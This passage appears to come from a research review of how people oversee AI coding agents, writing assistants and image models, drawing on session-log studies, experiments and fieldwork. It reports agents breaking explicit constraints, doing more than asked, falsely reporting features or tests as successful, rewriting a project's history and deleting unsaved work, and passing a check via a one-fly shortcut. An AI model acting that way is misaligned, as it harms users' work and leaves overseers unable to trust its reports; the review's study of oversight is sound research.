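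Of all messages, 24.0% reported a failure, 7.2% redirected the agent when its output missed the developer's intention, and 24.8% asked for changes to existing or half-finished code. Patching makes up 24% of messages if only failure reports count, and at most 56% if all three kinds do, since a message could carry several labels. Most of the difference comes from requests to change code, which may repair a defect or add a requirement. Tang and colleagues found that even corrections and descriptions of faults often introduced requirements that the developer had never mentioned.

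These averages combine very different ways of working. Among sessions with at least four messages, Tang and colleagues identified six loosely separated types. In the debugging type, which made up a fifth of these sessions, more than half of the messages were failure reports. In another 9%, developers gave a substantial instruction at the start and then wrote little more than "continue". The "continue" sessions would score much lower than the debugging sessions on any measure of patching, but their developers wouldn't necessarily have had more control.

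Developers who reported failures usually described symptoms or pasted error messages and left the diagnosis to the assistant. They also asked it how the program behaved instead of reading the code, and sometimes asked it to check its own work. Tang and colleagues worry that developers may come to rely on the assistant alone to tell them what the code does and whether it is correct. Such developers would still have causal power but would depend on the assistant for epistemic access.

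### What the corrections are about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents had done to prompt the corrections. It combined 20,574 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat and from SpecStory, the logging tool behind *Programming by Chat*, so its findings do not independently confirm those of the other two studies. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer's words showed that the agent had departed from an instruction or intention. A further check discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. An episode could have more than one label.

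| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or similar | 2.9% |

Faulty code, the obvious target of patching, accounts for fewer than one in five episodes. In the largest group, the agent broke a constraint. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Correcting this is error patching in the strict sense, but the developer has to remember the constraint, notice the breach and care enough to insist. A developer who had lost track of the goals would probably let the breach pass.

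In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important unspecified and the agent guessed plausibly but wrongly, for example by building an endlessly scrolling list when the developer wanted separate pages. In correcting the agent, the developer supplied the missing requirement. If the agent had asked beforehand, giving it that requirement would have been ordinary goal setting.

Inaccurate reports by the agent are a more direct problem for oversight. In these episodes, the agent said that a feature, test or upload had succeeded, and the developer then found that it hadn't. The logs contain only the false reports that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many developers believed a false report and never discovered the error.

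The conversation showed that the problem had been resolved in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent resolved it only after pushback, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues infer from this that safety currently depends on developers' attention. But the method almost guarantees a high figure for pushback, because an episode entered the data only if the developer pushed back or corrected the agent. This excluded mistakes that agents found and fixed before anyone complained. The result therefore shows that people do much of the visible correcting, but it doesn't establish that agents seldom correct themselves.

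In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. About 8% caused damage to the project that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent rewrote the project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. These figures also exclude any damage that nobody noticed during the conversation.

### Who makes the decisions

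Anthropic's June 2026 study used a language model to identify the meaningful decisions in the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, classify each as planning or execution, and attribute it to the user or to Claude. Averaged across sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

This is evidence against a strong version of the goals claim, in which people only repair what the agent decided to make. But a transcript shows who settled a question more reliably than who came up with the answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but the agent decided what the options were. The analysts in the farm trial also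 made their own choices, and these mostly matched the preference the agent had been assigned.

Suppose a session contains ten planning decisions and the classifier credits seven to the user. If the agent had suggested the answer in three of those seven, the user thought of only four, but the score is still 70%. The score can also be too low, because an agent may spell out a choice that the user's request had already implied.

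A share of decisions also gives large and small decisions equal weight, so choosing an application's purpose counts the same as postponing a test. Some important choices may not appear in the conversation as decisions at all. The school-trips application's users had not noticed its automatic deletion rule, and a classifier looking for decisions could easily have missed it too or classified it as execution.

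The classifier is hard to check. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistakes, and the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. The study also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so the 70% applies only to sessions in which a person took part. People may well have a smaller part in the decisions when the agent works without anyone in the conversation.

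Users who knew more about their task handed over more work at a time. Claude took about 12 actions per message for users whom the classifier rated as experts and about five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Users can therefore delegate a lot of execution and still steer well. But the comparison is partly circular. The classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the comparison can't independently show that experts are better at catching mistakes.

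A falling number of corrections could be misread. If many novices start using an agent, complaints may become rarer because fewer users know enough to complain.

### What changed as agents improved

In Anthropic's June study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, the clearest change in the study. The drop seems to contradict the composition claim directly, since agents improved over these months, but "fixing" meant repairing anything broken, whoever had broken it. Anthropic also gave each session only one label, for its main purpose. The fixing share therefore included a session in which a developer asked the agent to repair a ten-year-old program, but not one in which a developer asked for a new feature and then complained about it twenty times, which counted as building.

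The number of fixing sessions may not have fallen either. If it had stayed the same, a 74% rise in total sessions would have cut their share from 33% to 19%. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. Meanwhile, running and deploying software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. People evidently found new uses for the agent, which would lower the share of fixing sessions even if existing users did as much fixing as before.

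SWE-chat measures corrections over time more directly. Baumann and colleagues found that rates of pushback and interruption stayed relatively stable from January to September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Pushback should have fallen if handing over the coding made people passive, and risen if it reduced their role to patching. It did neither, but the users also changed as the dataset grew from 205 projects in its first release, in April, to 707 in the September release.

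Baumann and colleagues do not break pushback down by model. The first release had little variety in models, with Claude models producing 94.9% of the responses examined, according to Tang and colleagues. The stable rate therefore can't show whether people correct a stronger model less often than a weaker one when they give both the same work.

Between the two releases, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Either the agents wrote more useful code or users became less selective. The share was also higher in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and Baumann and colleagues offer the same two explanations for that.

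Their security scans give some reason to suspect that people check code less closely when agents write nearly all of it. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the coding and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session, so frequent objections did not keep these flaws out. However, the scanner looks for known risky patterns, and a single rule about automated build settings produced a third of the findings. Differences in the kind of project could also explain some of the gap, and the scans don't show what fraction of the flaws people caught.

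In the 20,574-session study, misalignment episodes fell by about 12 per 100 user messages between February 2025 and April 2026, based on the fitted trend. Better agents are an obvious explanation. Part of the fall could also come from a shift towards command-line agents, whose users wrote more messages per session and had fewer episodes per message.

Faulty code and wrong diagnoses also made up a smaller share of the remaining episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a larger one. Because the total fell, the larger share does not necessarily mean more cases. But if the trend continues, the remaining corrections will depend less on spotting a crash and more on users remembering what they asked for and doubting the agent's account of what it did, without an error message to prompt them.

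Experience with an agent also changes how people supervise it. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

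This interpretation is reasonable because a person who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting, so interruptions should become more useful once the approval prompts are gone. The Decoder's report on the study stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption.

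The figures don't show that experience caused either change. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have taken time to find the setting they wanted all along. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Those who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the agent, so they may have been more comfortable with it from the beginning.

People interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. A higher interruption rate is some evidence that people are watching, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught.

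The longest stretches of independent work also grew, with the minimum length of the top 0.1% of turns rising from 25 minutes in October 2025 to 45 in January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests to Anthropic that capability was not the only cause. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements could all have contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This is evidence against the idea that better agents need ever more correction, though people who work for the agent's developer are not typical users.

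### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. In an earlier article, it had reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts.

The high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are probably harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve them. If 30 of 1,000 prompts deserve rejection, a reviewer who reads every prompt and rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones. Ordinary logs don't record which commands were bad, so they can't be used to tell these reviewers apart. The experiment in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence of inattention.

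Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. This could be carelessness, or a sensible response to prompts that rarely matter. The approval rate covers only the prompts that remain, so it measures a shrinking part of people's control over the agent.

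Plans are easier to review than commands. A plan uses ordinary language, arrives before the work starts and describes what the agent intends to do as a whole. A user who can't tell whether a command is safe may see immediately that a plan solves the wrong problem. The 39% rejection rate is therefore good evidence that many people still actively make planning decisions. It doesn't show that they reject the right plans, because that would also require an independent judgment of which plans were bad.

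Users may also approve a revised plan after rejecting the first one. If they reject 39% of all plans and send each rejected plan back until they like it, 100 tasks produce about 164 plans and 64 rejections, and all 100 tasks end with an approved plan. Some of those rejections will be requests for small changes. People who ask for a plan may also be those who care most about the task, so the rejection rate might be lower if everyone had to review one.

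SWE-chat also suggests that people pay attention to plans. Submitting a finished plan accounts for 0.1% of all agent actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Some of these interruptions may be rejected plans that were logged as interruptions. However, the agents submitted fewer than 3,000 plans in the whole dataset, compared with more than 229,000 user messages, so most of the steering evidently happened without a formal plan.

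### Why the figures differ

Studies of these logs mostly count different things, so their figures for how much of people's work is patching could all be correct even when they seem to disagree. For example, a user might ask for an export button and then write nine more messages, including four complaints, three of them about the same ignored instruction. Anthropic's June study would record one building session and no fixing. Baumann and colleagues would record pushback in four turns out of ten. The 20,574-session study would probably record two episodes, since an episode can span several messages. The user might also have made 70% of the planning decisions.

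The definition a study uses affects the rate it reports, even when the sessions are largely the same. The 20,574-session study found about five misalignment episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, and roughly two-thirds of those sessions came from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 46% of turns. The 20,574-session study grouped messages into episodes and required clear evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer wanted.

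The studies also differ in their users. SWE-chat covers developers who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Two-thirds of the projects in *Programming by Chat* had a single contributor. Anthropic's data cover a much broader population, but only users of its own products. These differences may explain why the studies disagree about who stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than agents asked questions, which happened in only about 3% of turns.

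None of the logs isolates the effect of model capability. While the models improved, new users arrived, existing users gained experience, people tried more ambitious tasks and the products changed. When Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with automatic checks in August 2026, it also changed what users could approve or refuse, however closely they wanted to supervise. Any of these changes could lower the correction rate, and several together could cancel out and leave it flat.

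One remedy would be to give successive models the same work, but replaying old user messages doesn't work because a complaint about a premature commit makes no sense if the new agent never made one. *SWE-WhatIf* therefore extracts from each recording what the user wanted and what led them to object, then has a language model play the user with a new agent. The simulated user objects to an early commit only if one occurs. Researchers can use this method to count how many messages different agents need to complete the same work, which is close to the evidence the composition claim requires.

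In 52% of test replays, its simulated users asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. They also can't test the effectiveness claim, because they check every reply against a list of requirements and don't get bored, learn to trust the agent or leave the room while the agent works.

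## Records of writing and image making with AI

In the coding logs, people pushed back in nearly half of turns but still made most of the planning decisions. Records of writing and image making can show whether anything similar happens when what counts as a mistake is a matter of taste. A program that crashes has a defect regardless of anyone's opinion, but whether a paragraph in a story needs fixing depends on what the writer wants from it.

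### Writing with suggestions

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) presents an early, large keystroke record of people writing with a language model. In 1,445 sessions of at least ten minutes each, 63 paid crowd workers wrote stories and essays with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then pick one or keep typing. The record contains every insertion, deletion, cursor movement and request for suggestions, so anyone can replay a session from start to finish.

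Writers asked for suggestions about 12 times per session and accepted one 72% of the time, yet they typed 73% of the finished text themselves. The acceptance rate overstates how much they liked the suggestions, because a writer who disliked four of the five offered and took the other still counts as accepting, even if they later rewrote or deleted it. The instructions also told people to collaborate with the system, so some may have used it more than they would have at home.

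Habits differed much more between writers than between topics. Lee and colleagues scored how evenly the two sides shared the writing by counting the stretches that the writer typed, *H*, and the suggestions that the writer accepted, *M*:

equality = 1 − |*H* − *M*| / (*H* + *M*)

A session with 17 typed stretches and 3 accepted suggestions scores 0.3, about the average for stories. One writer averaged around 0.45 and another below 0.1 with the same tool and instructions, so an average across writers describes few of them well.

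Some of the editing was error patching. One writer accepted a GPT-3 sentence that misspelled "imminent" as "emminent", then corrected the spelling. But writers had few such errors to fix. In the finished texts, GPT-3's sentences had slightly fewer spelling and grammar errors per word than the writers' own, although writers had already filtered out the suggestions they disliked.

Other suggestions changed what the writer was making. In a story about a shapeshifter in love, GPT-3 suggested a sentence in which the woman was seeing a Dr. John about her asthma. The writer accepted it and built the plot on it. The shapeshifter takes a job at the clinic and shadows Dr. John so he can take over the patients when the doctor goes on vacation.

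Lee and colleagues searched for such cases by checking whether writers reused names that GPT-3 had introduced. In stories, 13% of accepted suggestions contained a new name, and writers later used 20% of those names. Writers made about 13 requests per story and accepted a suggestion 76% of the time, so they adopted roughly one name in every four stories. In essays, they adopted about one in every fifteen. The method misses every idea that isn't a name, so it underestimates GPT-3's influence.

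Adopting a name doesn't always mean adopting a goal. Another writer was already trying to name a stereotypical rich jock when GPT-3 suggested "Chadwick", and recognised that it fit. The writer of the shapeshifter story, however, seems to have found a plot in a suggestion.

### What people ask for after the first draft

Chat assistants usually write a whole draft, and the person then asks for changes. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) covers 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sessions date from 2023 and 2024 and average about two follow-up messages each. A language model labelled each user message as an original request or as one of eleven types of follow-up, and manual checks found 79% of the labels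 correct for Bing Copilot and 85% for WildChat.

Their types don't separate goal setting from patching, but their sample messages allow a rough sorting, which the last column of this table adds.

| Type of follow-up | Example from the logs | What the example does |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the request | Repeats a request for a video script and adds a length of 20 minutes | Adds a requirement |
| Asks a question | Asks what to put in an email's subject line | Seeks advice |
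| Asks for more outputs | Asks for 25 more strategies for a fictional kingdom | Explores options |
| Changes the style | Asks for a hotel description in 240 words | Adds a requirement |
| Adds content | Tells the assistant to mention discussions in a list of an intern's duties | Adds a requirement |
| Responds negatively | Complains that most of the two-syllable robot names have three syllables | Reports a defect |

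Mysore and colleagues found the common types of follow-up in 18–30% of sessions, while explicit praise, explicit complaints and polite replies each appeared in 1–5%. Writers evidently don't use most of their messages to tell the assistant that it has failed.

However, patching is probably more common than the complaints suggest, because none of the eleven types specifically covers pointing out an error. The negative type includes only replies that give no further detail. A message that names a mistake and asks for a correction is probably classified as a change of style or content, or as a restated request. Someone who restates a request may be adding a requirement or repeating one that the assistant ignored, and Mysore and colleagues recommend finding out why people restate requests.

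Two of the researchers also read samples of the conversations. People who wanted catchy text, such as a product name, asked for more versions to compare ideas. People writing cover letters or clinical notes mostly added facts that only they knew. Others changed the style to suit a particular reader. Much of this is setting goals, or at least supplying information. If a cover letter leaves out a job that the applicant never mentioned, the assistant hasn't made a mistake, and a more capable model would omit it too unless it could look up the applicant's history.

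The sample includes only sessions with at least two user messages, so it leaves out people who took the first draft or gave up after it. Chat logs also don't include edits people make after copying the text into an email or document, which the 2022 keystroke record does contain.

The logs provide a weak test of the composition claim. In an early analysis, Mysore and colleagues found no correlation between the model used in a conversation and the pattern of follow-ups. If better models turned writers into error patchers, the pattern might have differed between models. But people weren't assigned to models at random, and the follow-up types have no category for fixing specific errors, so they could easily hide a change in patching.

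### Labelling one exchange

The two kinds of input can be hard to separate. In an invented example, a woman asks a chat assistant to write a speech for Marta, a colleague who is retiring.

| What she writes | Closest type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She asks for a two-minute farewell speech. | Original request | Goal setting |
| 2. She complains that the draft lasts five minutes. | Negative response | Patching |
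| 3. She asks for a less sentimental tone. | Change of style | Unclear |
| 4. She adds a story about Marta and two trainees saving files from a flood. | Added content | Goal setting |
| 5. She points out that the new draft leaves out the trainees. | No type fits well | Patching |
| 6. She asks for a speech about how Marta trained newcomers instead. | Restated request | Goal setting |

The third message is patching if she already knew she disliked sentimental speeches, but goal setting if she found that out by reading a line about Marta's "golden years". She might not be sure which it was.

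So two or three of the six messages are patching. But a classifier that counts every objection to a draft as pushback could flag four, including the last, in which she changes the subject of the speech.

The fifth message fixes a defect, but it also leads to the sixth. While defending the trainees' place in the story, she realises they are what she wants to talk about. The two messages are labelled as different kinds of input, although she experienced them as one train of thought.

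### Longer prompts for a better image model

Writing logs, like coding logs, can't isolate the effect of a better model on what people ask for. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by randomly assigning people to image models. Few other experiments both vary a model's capability and record people's prompts.

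*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* originally reported the first experiment in 2024. In it, 1,893 people had up to 25 minutes to reproduce a target image and had to submit at least ten prompts. Some used DALL-E 2, some its stronger successor DALL-E 3, and some a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. No one knew which model they had. The models kept no record of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole image.

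People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The difference in length grew with successive attempts, and they were more likely to refine their previous prompt than to start over. The extra words seem to have been descriptive, since the proportion of nouns and adjectives stayed about the same.

Jahani and colleagues then measured how much the change in prompts had contributed. They ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 to see how much the better model improved the images without any change in prompts. The rest of the gain comes from the new prompts. In mid-2025, they repeated the experiment with 1,857 people who designed logos for invented clients, such as a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley.

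| Comparison of DALL-E 3 with DALL-E 2 | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prompt length | 24% | 25% |
| Share of the gain due to the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share of the gain due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% (not statistically significant) |
| Effect of hidden rewriting | Removed 58% of the gain | No clear effect |

The copying task is close to pure error patching. The experimenters chose the goal, the target stayed on the screen, and every prompt after the first was an attempt to remove a remaining difference between the image and the target. A better model led people to write more per attempt, and the extra effort improved their results. Jahani and colleagues found no clear benefit when they ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts through DALL-E 2, so the added detail helped only when the model could follow it.

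The experiment still doesn't test the composition claim. The target was fixed, so participants couldn't set their own goals and the share of patching couldn't change. Everyone also had to submit ten prompts, so the experiment can't show whether people with the better model would have stopped sooner.

The theory in the paper doesn't settle that question either. It makes the quality of the output depend on the model's capability θ, the person's skill *s* and the effort *x* put into prompting, where each unit of effort costs *k*:

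quality = 1 − e^(−θ*sx*)

A person who weighs quality against effort will then choose

*x* = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*)

In a draft from December 2025, Jahani and colleagues wrote that this effort rises with the model's capability, but in the published version they say only that it may change. The correction matters because the formula gives the opposite result when effort is only a small burden, as they assume it is. If *s* is 1 and *k* is 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best amount of effort from 7.8 units to 4.6. The participants nevertheless wrote longer prompts. One explanation, which the formula doesn't allow for, is that the better model made it worthwhile to describe details that the weaker one would have left out.

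In the logo task, prompts grew by as much as before but added little to the measured quality. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, judged quality by comparing pairs of logos and choosing the one that better satisfied the brief. If someone used the extra words to get the brewery a logo in a style they liked, that would not necessarily have improved the result on this measure. The 7% therefore describes how much people's changed prompts improved the logos by a common standard. It doesn't show how well the logos matched what each person wanted, which matters more for the goals claim.

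When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without showing them, it often added details that made it harder to copy a particular image. The added details did no measurable harm to the logos, because the brief left most of the design open and didn't rule them out. A system can therefore take over requirements most easily when a person hasn't yet formed any, since that person may accept the added details as part of the design, while someone with a definite target can see that something has gone wrong.

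Both experiments compare the same two models, which were already old by the time of the second experiment. Merali's experiment covered a much wider range of models, but it didn't measure what people asked them to do.

### Control over different stages

Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers from leading conferences on human-computer interaction. They distinguish agency (intentionally starting and directing an activity) from control (the means of carrying out an intention). They sort the means of control by four stages of an interaction: input, action, output and feedback. For instance, a tool might guide the user's request at the input stage and offer repeated revision at the feedback stage.

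A person can have a lot of control at one stage and little agency overall. Suppose a songwriter adjusts every bar of a generated melody but never questions the mood or structure the system picked. The songwriter would look active and demanding in the log, although the system had made the largest choices. Another songwriter might describe the mood and structure precisely, accept the first result and appear passive.

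The review covers research up to August 2024, and its search required the word "agency". It is more useful for understanding how designers can divide control between people and AI than how ordinary users actually divide it.

The division of control also affects how many corrections people have to make. In *Nine Potential Pitfalls when Designing Human-AI Co-Creative Systems*, Buschek, Mecke and colleagues (2021) imagine a text editor that keeps undoing the user's changes of wording because the model rates its own words as more probable, and a music tool that offers so many melodies that the composer spends the time exploring them instead of developing their own ideas. They don't expect better AI to remove such problems, since even a perfect image model is frustrating if users can't specify what they want through its controls. These scenarios were brainstormed, so they don't show how often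 the problems occur, but they identify a source of patching that could persist as models make fewer errors.

Designers can also try to get more input from people. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that leads authors through the whole writing process and asks for their contributions. Compared with a strong alternative system, it increased authors' engagement and sense of ownership, and both authors and outside readers preferred the resulting documents. As the farm trial showed, though, a sense of ownership is weak evidence about who made the important choices. A system that leads the process also makes some planning decisions, such as what the author should think about next.

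### Finding goals in drafts

In creative work, people make many corrections because they are finding out what they want, rather than because the system made a mistake. The woman writing the farewell speech couldn't have asked for one about newcomers before the idea occurred to her, and no model could have produced it just by following her instructions more accurately.

Better models should therefore remove some corrections and leave others. If the assistant had kept to two minutes and included the trainees, the second and fifth messages would have been unnecessary, and patching would have fallen from two or three of six messages to at most one of four. A session could also stay as long, or grow longer, if quick and easy drafts encouraged people to try more ideas. In either case, the number of corrections would not show that people were becoming error patchers.

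Without the mistake about the trainees, she might never have thought of the better speech. A polished first draft gives people fewer reasons to reconsider what they want, so they may accept a goal that they would have replaced after struggling with a worse draft. The records don't show how often this happens, but it would lower the patching share while also reducing people's control over the goals.

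Drafts can supply goals as well as reveal them. The shapeshifter's plan grew out of a sentence by GPT-3, and in the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, the assistant's bias influenced what people argued. An experimenter could separate discovery from influence by giving people the same assignment but randomly assigning them very different first drafts, then letting them revise for as long as they liked. If finished texts that began with the same draft were no more alike than those that began with different ones, the drafts would mainly have helped writers find their own goals. If the finished texts still resembled their first drafts in aim and argument, the system would have supplied much of the goal, however many corrections the writers had made.

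## Studies of workplaces

Session logs record what people type to a generative system, but not how the rest of their job changes. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked workers about this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks done with it. For each example, people reported whether they had thought critically, how much effort it took compared with working without AI, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves.

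The workers reported that they gathered less information but spent more effort verifying it, and that they solved fewer problems themselves but had to fit the AI's answers into their work. They also reported moving from carrying out tasks to what the researchers call stewardship, which means guiding the AI while remaining responsible for the result. Of these changes, only the added verification is clearly a search for errors. Someone who receives ten paragraphs of a proposal and keeps the two that suit the client is judging the output against a goal, even though a log would show only deletions. The survey therefore supports the idea that people do less of the work themselves, but not the idea that they have stopped pursuing goals and only correct errors.

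People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own. The checking model used earlier for older automation would predict both results. People who trust the AI more expect a lower error rate *p*, so checking seems less worthwhile to them, while people who trust themselves more expect a higher chance *d* of finding an error.

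But these are correlations between things people remembered about themselves. Someone doing an easy task, such as correcting the commas in an email, has good reason both to trust the AI and to think very little. Confident people may also rate their own thinking more highly. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers who missed a defect were almost as confident as those who fixed one, so a worker's report of having thought critically is weak evidence that they would have caught a mistake.

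### Before, during and after the agent's work

Interviews and fieldwork show in more detail what overseeing an agent involves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day for work, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents can do ordinary analyses in a way that scientists would accept.

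The two studies divide oversight in nearly the same way, but Passi worked on both, and also on *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The last column of this table adds a rough sorting by whether each practice deals with goals or errors.

| Name in the developer study | Name in the laboratory study | What people do | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
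| A priori control | Steering | Set permissions and standing instructions | Rules for many tasks |
| Co-planning | Steering | Work out a plan with the agent and split up the task | Goals and approach |
| Real-time monitoring | Real-time monitoring | Watch the agent and stop it if necessary | Mostly errors |
| Post hoc review | Post-hoc auditing | Check the output and how the agent produced it | Mostly errors, sometimes a missing goal |

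Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers what they did before, during and after the agent's work, and acknowledge that these questions shaped the categories. The categories are still useful because most research on oversight covers only the one in the last row.

Much of the planning concerned requirements. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent will just add T to the route, but the program also needs a new setting for how long the break lasts. The developer has to realise this and ask for it, which is goal setting at the level of detail where Kim and colleagues found that models contributed most. Other planning concerned the approach, as when a developer asked why the agent had proposed two classes (units of code) or wrote the hardest few lines as a guide for it.

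Developers planned carefully partly to have less to repair afterwards. Planning and patching can therefore substitute for each other, and a developer who patches a lot may just have planned too little. But it is hard to know how much to specify. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they couldn't always tell in advance how much help an agent would need, or when giving that help would take more effort than the agent saved.

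Members of the biology laboratory faced a similar problem when they debated whether to give agents a minimal prompt, with the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that a success would be weak evidence that the agent could find the method itself. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but produced more text, at a higher cost, with the maximal one. Ordinary users also have to decide how much of the method to leave to the agent, though they don't need to worry about making a test too easy. The scientists were also setting goals, because they were deciding what would count as success.

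Hardly any of the developers watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only glanced at it. The developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One went back to planning after an error, stopping the agent, rewriting the prompt and starting again, because in that developer's experience an agent that had gone wrong rarely got back on track after a correction.

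Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could do without watching the agents because the tasks they delegated were fairly small. This finding from the summer of 2025 may already be out of date, since agents now run for much longer and experienced Claude Code users interrupt them more often than beginners do. Evidence from the laboratory can't settle the matter, because members there run the agents first and examine the records later. Passi and Singh argue that monitoring agents in real time is exceptionally difficult, but they rely mainly on other research and on how agents work.

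The fieldwork does show how much a quick check can depend on knowing the subject. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Ryo, the lead researcher, plots the positions of the left and right leg tips over time. The two lines should alternate when a fly is walking, so if they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts.

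This check takes seconds but doesn't catch everything. Python indexes start at zero and MATLAB indexes start at one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. When that happens, the code still runs and the legs still alternate on the plot.

### The right number from the wrong method

Another of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's tolerance and the agent passed.

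In an invented example, five flies move at 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 millimetres per second, so their average speed is 12. An agent that measures only the middle fly also reports 12, but one that measures only the fastest reports 18. Members of the laboratory discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

Correcting this is error patching even by the strict test, since the researchers could have stated the rule about averaging before they saw the output. But to see that a correct number was a failure, they had to understand what the measurement was for. Expert patching can require as much knowledge of the goal as setting it does. Someone who spends all day on corrections may still understand the purpose, and would make fewer corrections of this kind if they lost sight of it.

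Examining the method also takes far longer than examining the answer. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

The developers had a similar problem with code. Some read all of it, and one approved every line because colleagues made decisions in meetings that depended on exactly what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. This variation looks like a sensible response to different stakes, and it makes any average of how closely developers review code hard to interpret.

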